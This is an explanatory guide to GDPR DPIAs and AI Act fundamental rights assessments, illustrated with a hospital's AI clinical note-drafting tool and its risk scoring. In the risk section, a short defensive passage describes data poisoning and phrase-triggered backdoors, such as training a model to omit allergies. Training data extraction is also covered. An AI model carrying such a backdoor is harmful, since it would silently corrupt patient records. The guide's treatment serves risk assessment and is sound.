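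The opinion also deals with models that a developer trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, another organisation that deploys it should carry out an appropriate assessment of whether the developer broke the law. How thorough this must be depends on the risks. The organisation might ask where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation and the earlier breach should not affect the later use.

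Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping*, a law firm's summary of draft guidelines that were open for comment until 30 October 2026, cites the EDPB's warning that deployers can face enforcement action if they skip the check on the vendor's training. The group's DPIA therefore has to include this check, even though the vendor is responsible for the training. A hospital that knows nothing about the training data should treat the model as containing personal data until it has evidence otherwise.

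### Who also needs a fundamental rights impact assessment

The AI Act requires a FRIA only from certain deployers, its term for organisations that use an AI system in their work. In the running example, the hospital group is both the deployer and the GDPR controller.

*Article 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a FRIA when two conditions are met. The system must be high-risk under Article 6(2), meaning it is listed in Annex III, and must not be used in critical infrastructure. The deployer must be a public body or a private organisation providing public services. Lenders that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness and insurers that use it to price life or health insurance must also carry out a FRIA, whether or not they provide a public service.

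The hospital group probably meets the condition for deployers, but drafting clinical notes is not on the Annex III list. The group therefore needs a DPIA for the tool but not a FRIA. That could change if the tool also ranked emergency patients by urgency, because Annex III lists emergency triage.

An AI system can also be high-risk under Article 6(1), through EU product law, and Article 27 does not mention that route. Under draft Commission guidelines, emergency triage systems may qualify as medical devices and be high-risk under Article 6(1), according to *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, an article from RAPS, a professional association for regulatory affairs. A hospital might argue that such a system needs no FRIA, but it would be safer to do one because emergency triage is also in Annex III.

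### When the AI Act duties start

No organisation has to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) yet, because the EU postponed this requirement in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law is separate from the proposed GDPR amendments. It is already in force, according to *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026), an overview updated on 28 October.

According to the Council of the European Union (2026), the obligations for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through product law. Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. This exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

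The DPIA duty has no such transition period. A hospital that introduced an AI triage system in January 2027 would need a DPIA first, even though the FRIA duty would not yet apply.

### Using one assessment for the other

The AI Act links the two assessments in both directions. When deployers of high-risk systems carry out a DPIA, Article 26(9) requires them to use the information that the provider (the developer or seller) supplies under Article 13, including the system's intended purpose, accuracy and known risks. The CNIL lets controllers base a DPIA on AI Act documentation, as long as it contains everything Article 35 of the GDPR requires.

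A deployer can also use its DPIA for the FRIA. The original Article 27(4), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* reproduces, said that the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA where the DPIA already met an obligation. The 2026 law changed this provision so that the deployer may cross-reference the DPIA or copy relevant parts of it into the FRIA. This makes it clearer that a deployer can reuse its work without merging the two documents.

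How much it can reuse depends on the subject. The table compares what Article 27(1) requires with what a typical DPIA would contain.

| Required in a FRIA | What the DPIA is likely to provide |
|---|---|
| The deployer's processes in which it will use the system | Most of it, in the description of the processing |
| How long and how often the deployer will use the system | Some of it, if the DPIA gives the duration and number of people |
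| The people and groups likely to be affected | The data subjects, but perhaps not others whom the system's results affect |
| Specific risks of harm to them | Risks from the use of personal data, with less on other harms |
| Human oversight | Some of it, if oversight is one of the safeguards |
| What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it handles complaints | Some of it, such as the plan for a data breach |

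A DPIA for a triage system would already cover which data the system reads and what happens if that data leaks, but it might include less about a patient who waits too long because the system ranked someone else first.

Pandit and Rintamäki (2024) compared the information that goes into a DPIA and a FRIA to find where a deployer could reuse the DPIA. They also set out the FRIA as a five-step process that software could support. They analysed legal requirements, so their paper shows which information could carry over but not how much time organisations would save.

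### Combined forms and official guidance

Catalonia has gone further than most places in developing practical forms. The combined template from DPD en xarxa starts with a shared description of the data, the processing, the AI system and the organisations involved, followed by a section for deciding whether each assessment is necessary. The DPIA takes up about 40 of the 64 pages and the FRIA only five, mostly tables for scoring risk. A hospital would describe its system once even if it needed both assessments, and could leave out the FRIA if it needed only a DPIA.

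The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) also has a separate method for the FRIA, which it presented in January 2025 after applying it to four real cases. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that the authority released free software for it on 7 October 2026. Users describe the system, choose the rights it could affect, give each right four risk ratings and work out the risk that remains after safeguards. The program runs on the user's computer and makes no remote connections, so a hospital could use it without sending details of its systems to anyone.

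A combined form may not be enough for a FRIA, because the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI regulation, is preparing an official template. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft is open for comment from 16 November 2026 until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version and notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act, of the results. They can still attach or cite parts of a DPIA. A DPIA usually stays inside the organisation, but anything the hospital copies into the FRIA template will go to that regulator, so it would be sensible to keep the two parts easy to separate.

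The EDPB and the Commission are also writing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. The EDPB and EDPS said in January 2026 that these would come out later that year. *A view from Brussels*, Roccia's report on a conference in Dublin in June, says a draft could appear soon and the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines could confirm that one document may cover both assessments. Gintarė Pažereckaitė, an EDPB legal officer, said at the conference that an organisation that needs a FRIA will most likely need a DPIA, but that the reverse isn't necessarily true.

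*AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, the slides for that session by Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia, also lists responsibility along the supply chain among the planned topics. Guidance on this could help settle what a customer may take from a vendor's assessment. Fazlioglu's October overview mentions no published joint guidelines, so they had probably not appeared by then. The hospital group doesn't need to wait for them, since its duty to assess the note-drafting tool comes from the GDPR alone.

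### A sample scope statement

The hospital group can now write down what its DPIA covers. It should do this before describing the system in detail, so that all contributors assess the same thing. The statement could read as follows.

> This assessment covers the use of an AI system to draft clinical notes from recorded adult outpatient consultations at all the hospital group's hospitals. The group is the controller, and a doctor checks and signs every note. The assessment covers data about patients, anyone who comes with them, the staff who speak during the consultation, and other people they mention. The processing includes recording, transfer to the vendor's servers in the EU and the United States, transcription, drafting, checking, copying the note into the patient's file, logging, and deletion of the audio and transcript. We assess the product version and settings named in the contract,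 including the language model on which the vendor built the product. We assume that the model contains personal data unless the vendor shows otherwise. We also check whether the vendor can show that it trained the model lawfully, but we do not assess the training itself, for which the vendor is responsible.

The group should also list what it has left out, with a reason for each item:

| Left out | Reason and what would bring it in |
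|---|---|
| Use of the recordings to train the vendor's models | The contract forbids it. A change would need a new assessment of the purpose and of the vendor's role. |
| Suggested diagnoses and ranking of patients by urgency | The group has switched these functions off. Turning them on would require a new DPIA and a check of the AI Act. |
| Use of the logs to judge doctors' performance | Managers have no access to the logs for this purpose. Any such use would need its own screening. |
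| Children's, psychiatric and emergency consultations | The risks differ, and the first launch does not include these departments. The group would extend the DPIA before they joined. |
| The patient record system | It has its own DPIA. This one covers only the transfer of notes into it. |
| The general office assistant | It has other purposes and users, so the group assesses it separately. |

Each exclusion has to match what happens in the hospital. If the urgency ranking is still running in the background, the group is processing data for that purpose even if the statement excludes it, and the DPIA is incomplete. Someone who knows the system should check the settings before the group approves the scope. The group also cannot divide one activity into parts to make each look harmless. For example, it could not assess the recording and the drafting separately and ignore that the tool sends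 a patient's entire consultation abroad to produce a note.

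## Describing the system and justifying its use of personal data

Once the hospital group has agreed the scope, it has to describe the tool in detail and show that it needs the personal data. The EU's draft common form for this is the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment ('DPIA')* (2026), which the board adopted on 10 March 2026 and opened for comment five weeks later. Part 0 of the form identifies the organisations involved, the planned launch date and the scope. Parts 1 to 3 contain the description, the legal analysis and the tests of necessity and proportionality. The remaining parts cover risk scoring, the views of the DPO and data subjects, and the final decision.

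### Status of the template

The template is still a voluntary draft, which the EDPB encourages organisations to use until it adopts a final version. The consultation closed on 9 June 2026, and *EDPB Publish Template DPIA*, a later note by the Irish law firm Hayes Solicitors, reports that the EDPB is reviewing the comments. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The European Banking Federation (EBF, 2026) fears that the EDPB's template will become a de facto standard once every national authority adopts it or uses it as a "meta-template" for its own form. The federation also asks whether the template's fields are compulsory, since the EDPB's explainer describes them as "a minimum amount of information that should always be documented". Afep's *EDPB template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), written for large French companies, welcomes a common template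 but notes that Article 35 does not currently provide for one. The Digital Omnibus would, so Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, another law firm's note, advises controllers to compare their own forms with the draft now.

### Data and purposes

Part 1 begins with a list of the personal data, in which the controller marks any special categories. Part 2 returns to the same list and requires a reason, the recipients and a retention period for each item. For the note-drafting tool, the main entries could look like this (the periods are invented):

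| Item | Whose data | Why the group needs it | When the group or vendor deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Patients, companions, staff and people they mention | The tool makes the transcript from it | When the doctor signs the note, or 24 hours after recording if that is sooner |
| Transcript | The same people | The doctor can check the draft against it | Seven days after recording |
| Draft note | Mainly the patient | The doctor corrects it | When the doctor signs the final note |
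| Signed note | Mainly the patient | Treatment, and the duty to keep patient records | When the legal period for patient records ends |
| Usage log | Doctors, and patients through their record numbers | Investigating mistakes and misuse | Six months after each entry |

Everything except the log is plainly health data. The log could also reveal health data, for example by showing that a patient attended a cancer clinic.

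It is unclear how detailed the list should be. The template refers to each data "item or element", which EBF thinks could mean hundreds or thousands of entries for one activity. A hospital would have the same problem if it listed every symptom separately. Broad categories are probably enough, as long as the group separates data that it stores in different places or deletes at different times.

The group then states its "specific and explicit" purposes. "Improving care" is too vague to test. "Drafting notes from recordings with AI" describes the method, so it rules out every alternative in advance. A better purpose would be "to reduce the time doctors spend writing notes without making the notes less accurate".

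### Whether the vendor reuses the data

In a separate field on secondary uses, the controller must state whether anyone may reuse the data for another purpose, under what conditions, and whether that purpose is compatible with the original one. For an AI system, the main question is whether the vendor trains models on customers' inputs.

The group should ask about each kind of data separately. A vendor may promise not to train on recordings but keep the doctors' corrections, which are valuable because they pair a wrong draft with the right text. A contract may also allow the vendor to use data "to improve our services" without mentioning training. If the contract forbids all such reuse, the group can say so in a sentence and cite the clause.

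EBF wants the EDPB to delete this field, arguing that controllers cannot usefully assess hypothetical future uses. CEDPO (2026), a confederation of European data protection officers' associations, would keep it but limit it to uses the controller can foresee. That seems better for AI, because training on customer data is a foreseeable use that a hospital could easily overlook.

### The route the data takes

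Next, the controller divides the processing into stages, ideally with a diagram. The EDPB's explainer has five headings, under which the group would need to find out the following:

- **Collection:** what the microphone picks up, when recording starts and stops, and what the doctor tells the patient beforehand.
- **Use:** which model makes the transcript, which one writes the note, and whether the tool adds anything from the patient's file.
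- **Storage:** where the audio, transcripts and logs are, including copies in backups and error reports, and who can open them.
- **Sharing and transfer:** which companies receive the data, in which countries, and under what legal arrangement.
- **Deletion:** what starts each deletion, and whether it reaches the copies held by the vendor's own suppliers.

Logs need particular care because there may be three sets of them. The hospital records who used the tool, the vendor records errors, and the cloud company records traffic on its servers. A statement that "the logs are in the EU" might be true of only one set. Even if all the servers were in the EU, the group would have to ask whether support staff in the United States could open the logs.

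The controller also lists the assets that the processing relies on. The EDPB wants only assets whose failure or misuse could plausibly affect people's rights, grouped to keep the list manageable. The hospital group would include the recording app, the connection to the vendor, the speech and language models, the link to the patient record system, and the vendor's support staff, but could leave out the keyboards. It should give the version of each model, because a vendor can replace a model without changing anything the doctor sees.

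In their joint *Response to the Public Consultation of the European Data Protection Board* (2026), the DPOs of the European Parliament, the Council, the European Medicines Agency and three other EU bodies call for AI examples in this part of the template or its explainer. They also suggest a map of international transfers that shows the data, recipients, countries, purposes and safeguards together.

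### Legal basis

All processing of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR, and the controller must match each purpose to a basis. A public hospital would normally rely on its task in the public interest. A private one might rely on its contract with the patient or on its legitimate interests, which it would have to weigh against the patient's interests and rights.

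Processing health data also requires an exception under Article 9. The most likely one covers processing that is necessary for diagnosis or care, on the basis of law or a contract with a health professional, and subject to professional secrecy. The group would have to explain why drafting the note is part of providing care, and would find it much harder to argue the same for training the vendor's commercial models.

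The doctor will ask patients before recording, but the group can rely on a legal basis other than consent and still let patients refuse the recording as a safeguard. If the group relied on consent, patients could withdraw it at any time, and the group would then have to stop any processing that depended on it. National law may still require consent for the recording itself, so the DPIA should state which kind of permission the doctor is asking for.

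One product can involve several legal bases. The hospital group might rely on its public task to draft notes and on a legal obligation to keep the signed ones. EBF complains that the template seems to expect a single basis for each purpose, while the EU bodies' DPOs want a clearer link between each basis and each step. The group can address both points by listing "drafting notes" and "keeping patient records" as separate purposes.

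### Correcting, erasing and objecting

Controllers must describe how people can exercise their rights, discuss whether the arrangements work, and mark each one as planned, partially implemented or implemented. The EDPB reserves "implemented" for measures that operate in the live system, with evidence that they work. Before launch, the accurate status for many arrangements will be "planned".

If a patient finds that her note lists a drug she has never taken, the doctor can correct the signed note, but the mistake may remain in the transcript and in a letter already sent to her family doctor. The DPIA should therefore name the person who handles correction requests, the systems that person must check, and how the hospital tells anyone who received the wrong version.

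The vendor can delete the audio early if the patient asks, but the hospital may have a legal duty to keep the signed note. If the vendor had trained a model on the recording, deleting the file would not remove what the model had learned from it. The vendor might have to retrain the model or filter its outputs, and neither is quick. Banning training therefore also makes the right to erasure easier to honour.

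The draft template combines some rights in one row, such as access and portability (receiving data in a form that another organisation can reuse). A hospital that relies on its public task must give patients access to their data, but the right to portability does not apply. For this reason, the EU bodies' data protection officers want controllers to assess each right individually. A hospital using the template can add rows to separate the rights.

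### Errors and human checks

The template has a field for data quality, where controllers give metrics, requirements or thresholds. CEDPO says the field needs a clearer explanation and examples. The ICO is more specific about AI and wants the DPIA to explain any variation or margin of error that may affect fairness.

Suppose the hospital group tests the tool on 200 simulated consultations with actors, because it cannot record real patients before it finishes the DPIA. Fourteen of the drafts (7%) contain a serious error, such as a wrong dose. The rate is 5% for fluent speakers of the local language (8 of 160) and 15% for people who speak it as a second language (6 of 40). The numbers are small, but a threefold difference is a good reason to test more second-language speakers before launch. A DPIA that gave only the 7% average would not show this difference.

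The ICO also wants controllers to record how much people are involved in decisions, and at what stage. Where staff review automated decisions, the controller must make the review meaningful and record that staff can overturn the result. The note-drafting tool makes no such decisions, but its safety similarly depends on doctors checking its drafts. In the same test, doctors correct most of the faulty drafts, and only four of the 200 signed notes still contain a serious error. The group should report the error rates before and after checking, because the difference shows how much it relies on doctors reading carefully. Doctors may read less carefully at the end of a real clinic than in a test.

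A description with this much detail can be hard for patients to follow. The ICO suggests it may be good practice to keep two versions, a full technical one for specialists and a simpler one that explains how the input data relates to the results. The law does not require two versions, but the group could use the simpler one when it asks patients' representatives for their views. The group may copy a data-flow diagram from the vendor's manual, though the ICO advises against copying large sections of a supplier's text.

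### Necessity

Part 3 starts with the effects on people when everything works as planned. Some patients might not mention a drinking problem because they know the tool is recording, and doctors might feel watched. Leaks and malfunctions belong in part 4, with the rest of the risk assessment.

The controller then has to show that the processing is necessary. According to the EDPB, this means that the processing is effective and is the option that intrudes least on people's rights. The EDPB asks for evidence that the processing works to the required level and a comparison with the alternatives. The ICO adds that a controller needs evidence of a problem and a reasoned argument that AI is a sensible solution, not just that the technology is available.

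For the hospital group, the problem is time. Suppose its doctors see 20 patients a day and have 45 minutes a day for notes. It compares four options using the simulated consultations, again with invented results:

| Option | Time per note | Time per day | Signed notes with a serious error | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing afterwards | 6 minutes | 120 minutes | 4% | None |
| Dictating a summary | 4 minutes | 80 minutes | 4% | The doctor's voice |
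| The tool, keeping audio for 30 days | 2 minutes | 40 minutes | 2% | The whole consultation, for a month |
| The tool, deleting audio within a day | 2 minutes | 40 minutes | 2% | The whole consultation, for a day at most |

Dictation is less intrusive than the tool, but it is too slow to solve the problem. The group can therefore argue that it needs to record consultations. It cannot justify keeping the audio for 30 days, since the tool works equally well when the vendor deletes the audio within a day. The group should examine the use of American servers in the same way. If the vendor offered an equally good service hosted only in the EU, sending consultations to the US would be hard to defend.

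The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on time. The difference between 4% and 2% is only eight notes against four, which could be chance. The group found no sign that the tool makes notes worse, but it cannot claim that the tool makes them better. The ICO recommends comparing human and machine accuracy side by side in this way where AI supplements or replaces human decisions.

The result also depends on the 45-minute figure. If managers chose it after seeing the test results, the comparison would prove nothing, so the group should take the figure from existing timetables and record the source.

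### Proportionality

Necessary processing can still be disproportionate. In the proportionality test, the controller weighs the benefits of the processing against its effects on people's rights. The EDPB calls necessity a precondition for this test. A tool that does not work has no benefits to weigh, and if a less intrusive method would achieve the purpose, the benefits cannot justify the extra intrusion, however large they are.

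The benefits can go to the data subjects, the organisation or society. The tool would save each doctor 80 minutes a day compared with typing, and doctors could look at their patients instead of a screen. But the vendor would receive each conversation in full, including remarks that no doctor would write down. Some patients might hold back information. Patients who speak the language less well would face more errors.

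The evidence for this test includes error rates for each group and patients' views. The ICO also wants controllers to consider whether people would reasonably expect an AI system to process their data, and to document any trade-offs, such as using more data to make a system more accurate. For example, keeping the audio longer might help doctors resolve disputes about a note, but it would expose more patients if the recordings leaked.

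For ordinary outpatient consultations, the group could reasonably conclude that the tool is proportionate if patients can refuse it without losing care, doctors can pause the recording, and further tests show that doctors' checks of the drafts remove the extra errors for second-language speakers. The same saving of time might not justify recording in a sexual health clinic, where patients have more to lose from a leak and may be less willing to speak, so the group could leave that clinic out. It would also have to repeat the proportionality test if managers filled the saved 80 minutes with more appointments, since patients would then benefit less and doctors might check the drafts in a hurry.

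### Criticism of the template

The consultation responses disagree about whether the template is too long or not specific enough. IAB Europe's *Response to the public consultation on the EDPB DPIA Template* (2026), from the digital advertising industry, calls it "too complex and sophisticated" for many organisations. EBF objects that several sections overlap and some go beyond Article 35. It wants to let banks refer to existing records instead of copying them. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents the medical technology industry, thinks the template may help organisations with little experience of DPIAs but says its sector has established practices. The Czech Data Protection Association's *Comments on the EDPB's DPIA Template* (2026) are more favourable and call the template "a very well-prepared document".

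Some repetition is deliberate because, according to the EDPB, it makes each compulsory element explicit and easy to trace. That may help a regulator, but entering the same fact in several places also makes contradictions more likely after an update.

The EU bodies' DPOs mostly want more guidance. They doubt that references to general guidelines on necessity and proportionality are practical enough, and suggest asking directly which alternatives the controller considered and why it rejected them. They also want controllers to explain anything left out of the assessment, whereas EBF would delete that requirement as confusing. The DPOs have the stronger case for AI products, because customers often switch off some of a tool's functions and a reader needs to know which ones.

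d.pia.lab, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, likes the template's structure and its focus on data subjects. It wants clearer criteria for judging less intrusive alternatives and a better explanation of how proportionality relates to risk assessment. The two are easy to confuse, since both deal with harm to people. CEDPO also finds the order of part 3 odd, because controllers describe the effects on people before they decide whether the processing is necessary. There is a reason for that order: a controller cannot identify the least intrusive option without knowing how each one affects people. The EDPB could make this clearer.

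Several responses also deal with AI. d.pia.lab asks for closer coordination with the AI Act and for guidance on systems that an organisation uses in several activities, which would help with products like the hospital's office assistant. EBF wants the DPIA aligned with the FRIA. CEDPO proposes a short AI prompt that covers matters such as bias, human oversight and explainability, and refers to any AI Act documents instead of copying them. CEDPO also proposes separating core fields from those needed only for complex or risky processing, which could satisfy many of the critics on both sides.

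The template is voluntary, so the hospital group can make these changes itself. It could attach one page on the AI system that gives the model versions, the source of the training data, the rule on reuse, the error rates by patient group and how doctors check drafts. It could borrow the AI headings from the Catalan DPIA-FRIA form.

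## Scoring and reducing the risks of machine learning

After testing whether the tool is necessary and proportionate, the hospital group has to identify the ways the tool could harm people, score each one and decide what to do about it.

### Harm when the tool works and harm when it fails

The EDPB template separates harms that occur even when everything works as planned from those caused by errors, misuse and attacks. For example, a patient might not mention a drinking problem because they are being recorded, even if the system works as planned. Part 4 covers errors, misuse and attacks, such as a doctor opening a neighbour's transcript or a criminal stealing the recordings. The controller must consider at least unlawful access to data, unwanted changes to it and its loss.

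The division makes it harder to treat a DPIA as a security check. One privacy professional told Wairimu and colleagues that many people involved in assessments worry only about outside hackers. A hospital that did the same would overlook the silent patient.

AI makes it harder to tell a design flaw from a malfunction. When a language model writes something false about a patient, it has produced plausible text, as its makers trained it to do, so the mistake could count as either. It doesn't matter much which part of the form the group uses, because the risks it scores in part 4 must include both kinds.

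### Terms and formula

| Term | Meaning in the template | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An event or circumstance that could harm people's rights | A stranger obtains the recordings |
| Risk source | The underlying cause | The vendor set up a server wrongly |
| Impact | The consequences for the people concerned | An employer learns of an employee's depression |
| Inherent risk | The level of risk with the safeguards already in the plan | The risk of a leak when the vendor deletes audio within a day |
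| Residual risk | The level that remains after the controller adds safeguards | The risk of a leak once the group also shortens the storage of transcripts |

The usual formula is risk = likelihood × severity. Likelihood is the chance that the threat occurs, and severity is how badly it would affect people. The controller chooses the scales, usually with two to five levels, explains what each level means and sets the limit above which it will not accept a risk.

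The EDPB's "inherent risk" already takes planned safeguards into account, which can cause confusion because many risk managers use the term for the risk before any safeguards. The template also lets controllers adjust a score for other factors. A very large number of people or their dependence on the controller would raise the score, and safeguards would lower it, so a careless assessor could count the same safeguard twice.

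### Risks specific to AI

Two regulators have listed risks that controllers should consider for AI systems. The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) is for the EU's own institutions, which follow a separate regulation with rules similar to the GDPR's. It pairs each risk with technical safeguards but leaves the scoring to each organisation, because likelihood and severity depend on the circumstances. It doesn't cover ordinary IT risks such as phishing, which the hospital group would have to add.

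The CNIL's list is shorter and includes broader harms, such as effects on democracy. Its safeguards mostly protect data during development. The hospital group cannot apply many of them itself, so it has to find out whether the vendor has applied them.

### Memorised data that someone can extract

A model that learns its training examples too closely may memorise and repeat some of them. An attacker may also be able to reconstruct details about a person from the model's outputs, or work out whether that person's data was in the training set. If the training set came from a cancer clinic, just knowing that someone's data was in it would reveal a probable diagnosis.

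The developer can reduce the risk by training on less personal data or stopping before the model starts to memorise it. It can also use differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise so that no individual's data has much influence on the result. Too much noise makes the model less accurate. Another option is synthetic data, which consists of artificial records with the same statistical patterns as real ones. Attackers may still work out whose records those patterns came from, so the EDPS recommends combining synthetic data with other safeguards.

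A developer can also block outputs that copy the training data word for word, but a close paraphrase could still get through. The title of the research paper that the EDPS cites for this technique warns of "a false sense of privacy".

Once a model has been trained, the only sure way to remove a person's data is to retrain it from scratch without that data, which is expensive. Cheaper methods adjust the existing model but may leave traces of the data. Filtering the model's output leaves the data in the model.

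The hospital group's best safeguard is the clause that forbids the vendor from training on the group's recordings. The clause protects the group's own patients, but not the people whose data the vendor used earlier.

### False statements about real people

A language model predicts which words are likely to come next and does not look up facts. If most patients with a condition take a certain drug, the tool might add that drug to a note even though nobody mentioned it. The EDPS warns that this can happen even when the training data is good. The CNIL is mainly concerned about people's reputations, but in a hospital a false statement could also lead to the wrong treatment.

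The EDPS recommends testing with unusual cases and having people review the output. The cases could include patients who correct themselves mid-sentence and drugs with similar names. Such tests cover only the problems someone thought of, and the results can go out of date if the hospital changes its microphones or introduces the tool in a new clinic. The EDPS also suggests checking whether a simpler method would work for part of the task. For example, the tool could copy doses directly from the transcript, which would prevent invented doses but not transcription errors.

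The EDPS distinguishes statistical accuracy, which is how often a system is right, from the legal duty to keep personal data accurate. Even if 98% of notes are correct, the hospital still has to correct the other 2%.

### Unequal error rates

A system usually performs worse for people who are rare in its training data. In one of the EDPS's examples, a healthcare system trained mostly on data from urban hospitals may work less well in rural areas. The design can also cause poor performance, for example when a developer tunes a model only for overall accuracy. The model may then perform poorly for a small group, because errors about that group hardly change the average.

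The developer can collect more varied data or give more weight to examples from underrepresented groups. Extra weight helps only if there are enough examples to learn from. Deleting sensitive details is also not enough, because other data can reveal them. A postcode may indicate income, and a recording contains the speaker's accent.

Customers can measure the error rate for each group, as the hospital did for second-language speakers. But measuring it by ethnic origin would itself require special category data. Testing is easier with volunteers in simulated consultations, though they may not speak like worried patients. If the vendor cannot correct a difference in error rates, the hospital can have doctors dictate their notes for the patients affected.

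### Reviewers who defer to the machine

A doctor who has seen hundreds of correct drafts may start signing them without reading them. The CNIL says a reviewer might simply follow a system because it provides nothing to check its output against, or because they fear trouble with their superiors if they disagree with it. Staff can also misunderstand the output. The EDPS gives the example of a doctor who treats a tool's estimate of a 0.8 probability of disease as a definite diagnosis.

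The EDPS recommends training, clear documentation, techniques that explain a model's output, and regular audits of how staff interpret it. For the note-drafting tool, each sentence in a draft could link to the relevant part of the transcript, so the doctor could check a dose in seconds. This helps only if the doctor uses the links, and the links would not show what the draft left out. A confidence score could make matters worse, because a language model can give a wrong statement a high score, and doctors might check only the sentences marked as doubtful.

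The group can measure the problem by putting known errors into practice drafts and counting how many the doctors find. It should repeat the test after a few months, since doctors are likely to be most careful when the tool is new.

### Poisoned data

An attacker may alter the training data or the model itself so that the system makes mistakes. Some attackers add a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when a particular word or phrase appears. If the vendor trained the model on doctors' corrections, someone with access to those corrections could teach it to leave out certain allergies.

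The CNIL recommends limiting access to training data, tracking who changes it, and hiring testers to attack the system. The EDPS also recommends statistical checks for unusual entries and records of where the data came from. But poisoned examples can look normal, and ordinary tests will not reveal a backdoor unless they include the trigger. The hospital cannot inspect the training data, so it has to rely on the vendor's evidence and on security testing.

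### Scoring a false statement

The hospital group scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and accepts risks that score 10 or less. It uses one likelihood scale for mistakes in notes and another for single events such as a leak. All the figures are invented.

| Level | Signed notes with the mistake | Chance of a single event in a year | Severity for the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | Under 1% | Brief annoyance |
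| 2 | 0.1% to 3% | 1% to 5% | A problem they can easily put right |
| 3 | Over 3% to 6% | Over 5% to 20% | Distress or expense that takes effort to put right |
| 4 | Over 6% to 20% | Over 20% to 50% | Serious harm, such as wrong treatment |
| 5 | Over 20% | Over 50% | Irreversible harm, or serious harm to very many people |

In the group's test, 7% of drafts contained a serious error. If those errors went straight into patients' records, the likelihood would be 4. The severity is also 4, because a wrong dose could lead to wrong treatment, so the score would be 4 × 4 = 16. After doctors reviewed the drafts, 2% of the signed notes still contained a serious error. That lowers the likelihood to 2 and the score to 2 × 4 = 8, which is under the limit.

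The plan has included this review from the start, so the inherent risk, as the EDPB defines it, is 8. The score of 16 is still worth recording because the risk would rise to that level if doctors stopped reading the drafts, even with no change to the software.

The group should also score the risk for second-language speakers separately. If two of the four faulty notes came from the 40 consultations with these speakers, their error rate after review would be 5%, which is level 3 and gives a score of 12. Two notes are too few for a reliable estimate, but the group should not ignore a score over its limit.

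As a safeguard, the group could have doctors read the drugs and doses back to these patients before signing the notes. If a further test of 200 consultations then found four faulty notes, the rate would be 2% and the residual risk would be 8. In the template, the group also records who will introduce this step, by when, and how it will check that doctors follow it.

These results depend heavily on whether the group measures likelihood for one note, one patient or the whole hospital. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would still sign a seriously wrong note about every two and a half days. The risk to one patient at one appointment is low, but some patient will almost certainly be affected. A patient with ten appointments would have about an 18% chance of at least one serious error, assuming each appointment carries the same independent risk. That is level 4 on the group's scale, which brings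 the score back to 16. The DPIA should therefore state which measure it uses.

### A severe leak with a low score

The group also considers a mass leak of recordings. It puts the chance at under 1% a year, so the likelihood is 1. The severity is 5 because a leak could permanently expose intimate details about thousands of people. The score is 1 × 5 = 5, well under the limit and lower than the score for a false statement.

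A footnote in the EDPB's explainer says that a risk may be unacceptable if the potential harm is very severe, even if it is unlikely. The group therefore cannot dismiss the leak just because its score of 5 is less than 10.

Multiplication hides the difference between a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. If the tool almost always made patients repeat a sentence, that would score 5 × 1 = 5, the same as the leak. The levels are only a ranking, but the formula treats level 5 as five times as bad as level 1, when the real difference could be a thousandfold. *Privacy Risk Assessment* (2017) makes the related point that with such ratings, it may be impossible to say whether a mild but likely risk should rank above a severe but unlikely one.

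The limit of 10 would even allow the leak's likelihood to rise to level 2. At the top of that level, the chance of a leak is 5% each year, or about 40% over ten years, which few patients would call acceptable.

The EDPS avoids this problem in its example of a risk matrix, a table that gives a rating for each combination of likelihood and severity. The matrix has four levels of each and rates the worst severity "very high" at every likelihood. Although the EDPS describes risk as a product, simple multiplication would give a score of 4 to both the least likely event with the worst severity and the most likely event with the mildest, whereas the matrix rates the first "very high" and the second "medium".

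Taken literally, such a matrix would make some risks impossible to accept. A hospital could never keep electronic patient records, for example, because a mass leak is always possible. The EDPB is more flexible, saying only that a very severe risk *may* be unacceptable. The hospital group could sensibly require management to discuss every risk with a severity of 5, whatever its score, and to give reasons if it accepts one.

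This rule would also encourage the group to reduce both the likelihood of a leak and the harm it could do. Suppose 300 doctors use the tool and each sees 20 patients a day. If the vendor deletes audio within a day, a thief could steal about 6,000 recordings. If it kept the audio for 30 days, the number would be over 120,000. The vendor also keeps transcripts for seven days, so a thief could steal about 30,000 of those. The group could cut this number by shortening the period, but a leak would be just as harmful to a patient whose transcript was still stored. If the group concludes that the risk is still high after its safeguards, it must consult the supervisory authority.

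### Criticism of the scores

Many practitioners doubt that risk scores mean much. Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten (2023), in *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment*, compared focus groups of privacy professionals from January 2018 and November 2019, before and after the GDPR took effect. In the second round, participants agreed that likelihood was harder to judge than impact. One called estimating it "finger in the wind" and another "an educated guess". Some said they had no training in risk assessment. They suggested that organisations pool their records of data breaches, which makes sense because a single hospital, for example, has too few breaches to estimate how often they happen.

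The Belgian Cyber Security Coalition's *privacy and dpia a tough challenge* likewise says that assessors too often rely on "gut feeling". Some of the professionals whom Wairimu and colleagues interviewed multiplied likelihood by impact, each rated on a scale of 1 to 5. Others objected that the resulting scores are not really precise, or that the harms and benefits fall on different people and cannot be compared. One preferred to judge severity by the worst case. Half of the 26 interviewees described difficulties with assessing or reducing risks, though not all of these concerned scores.

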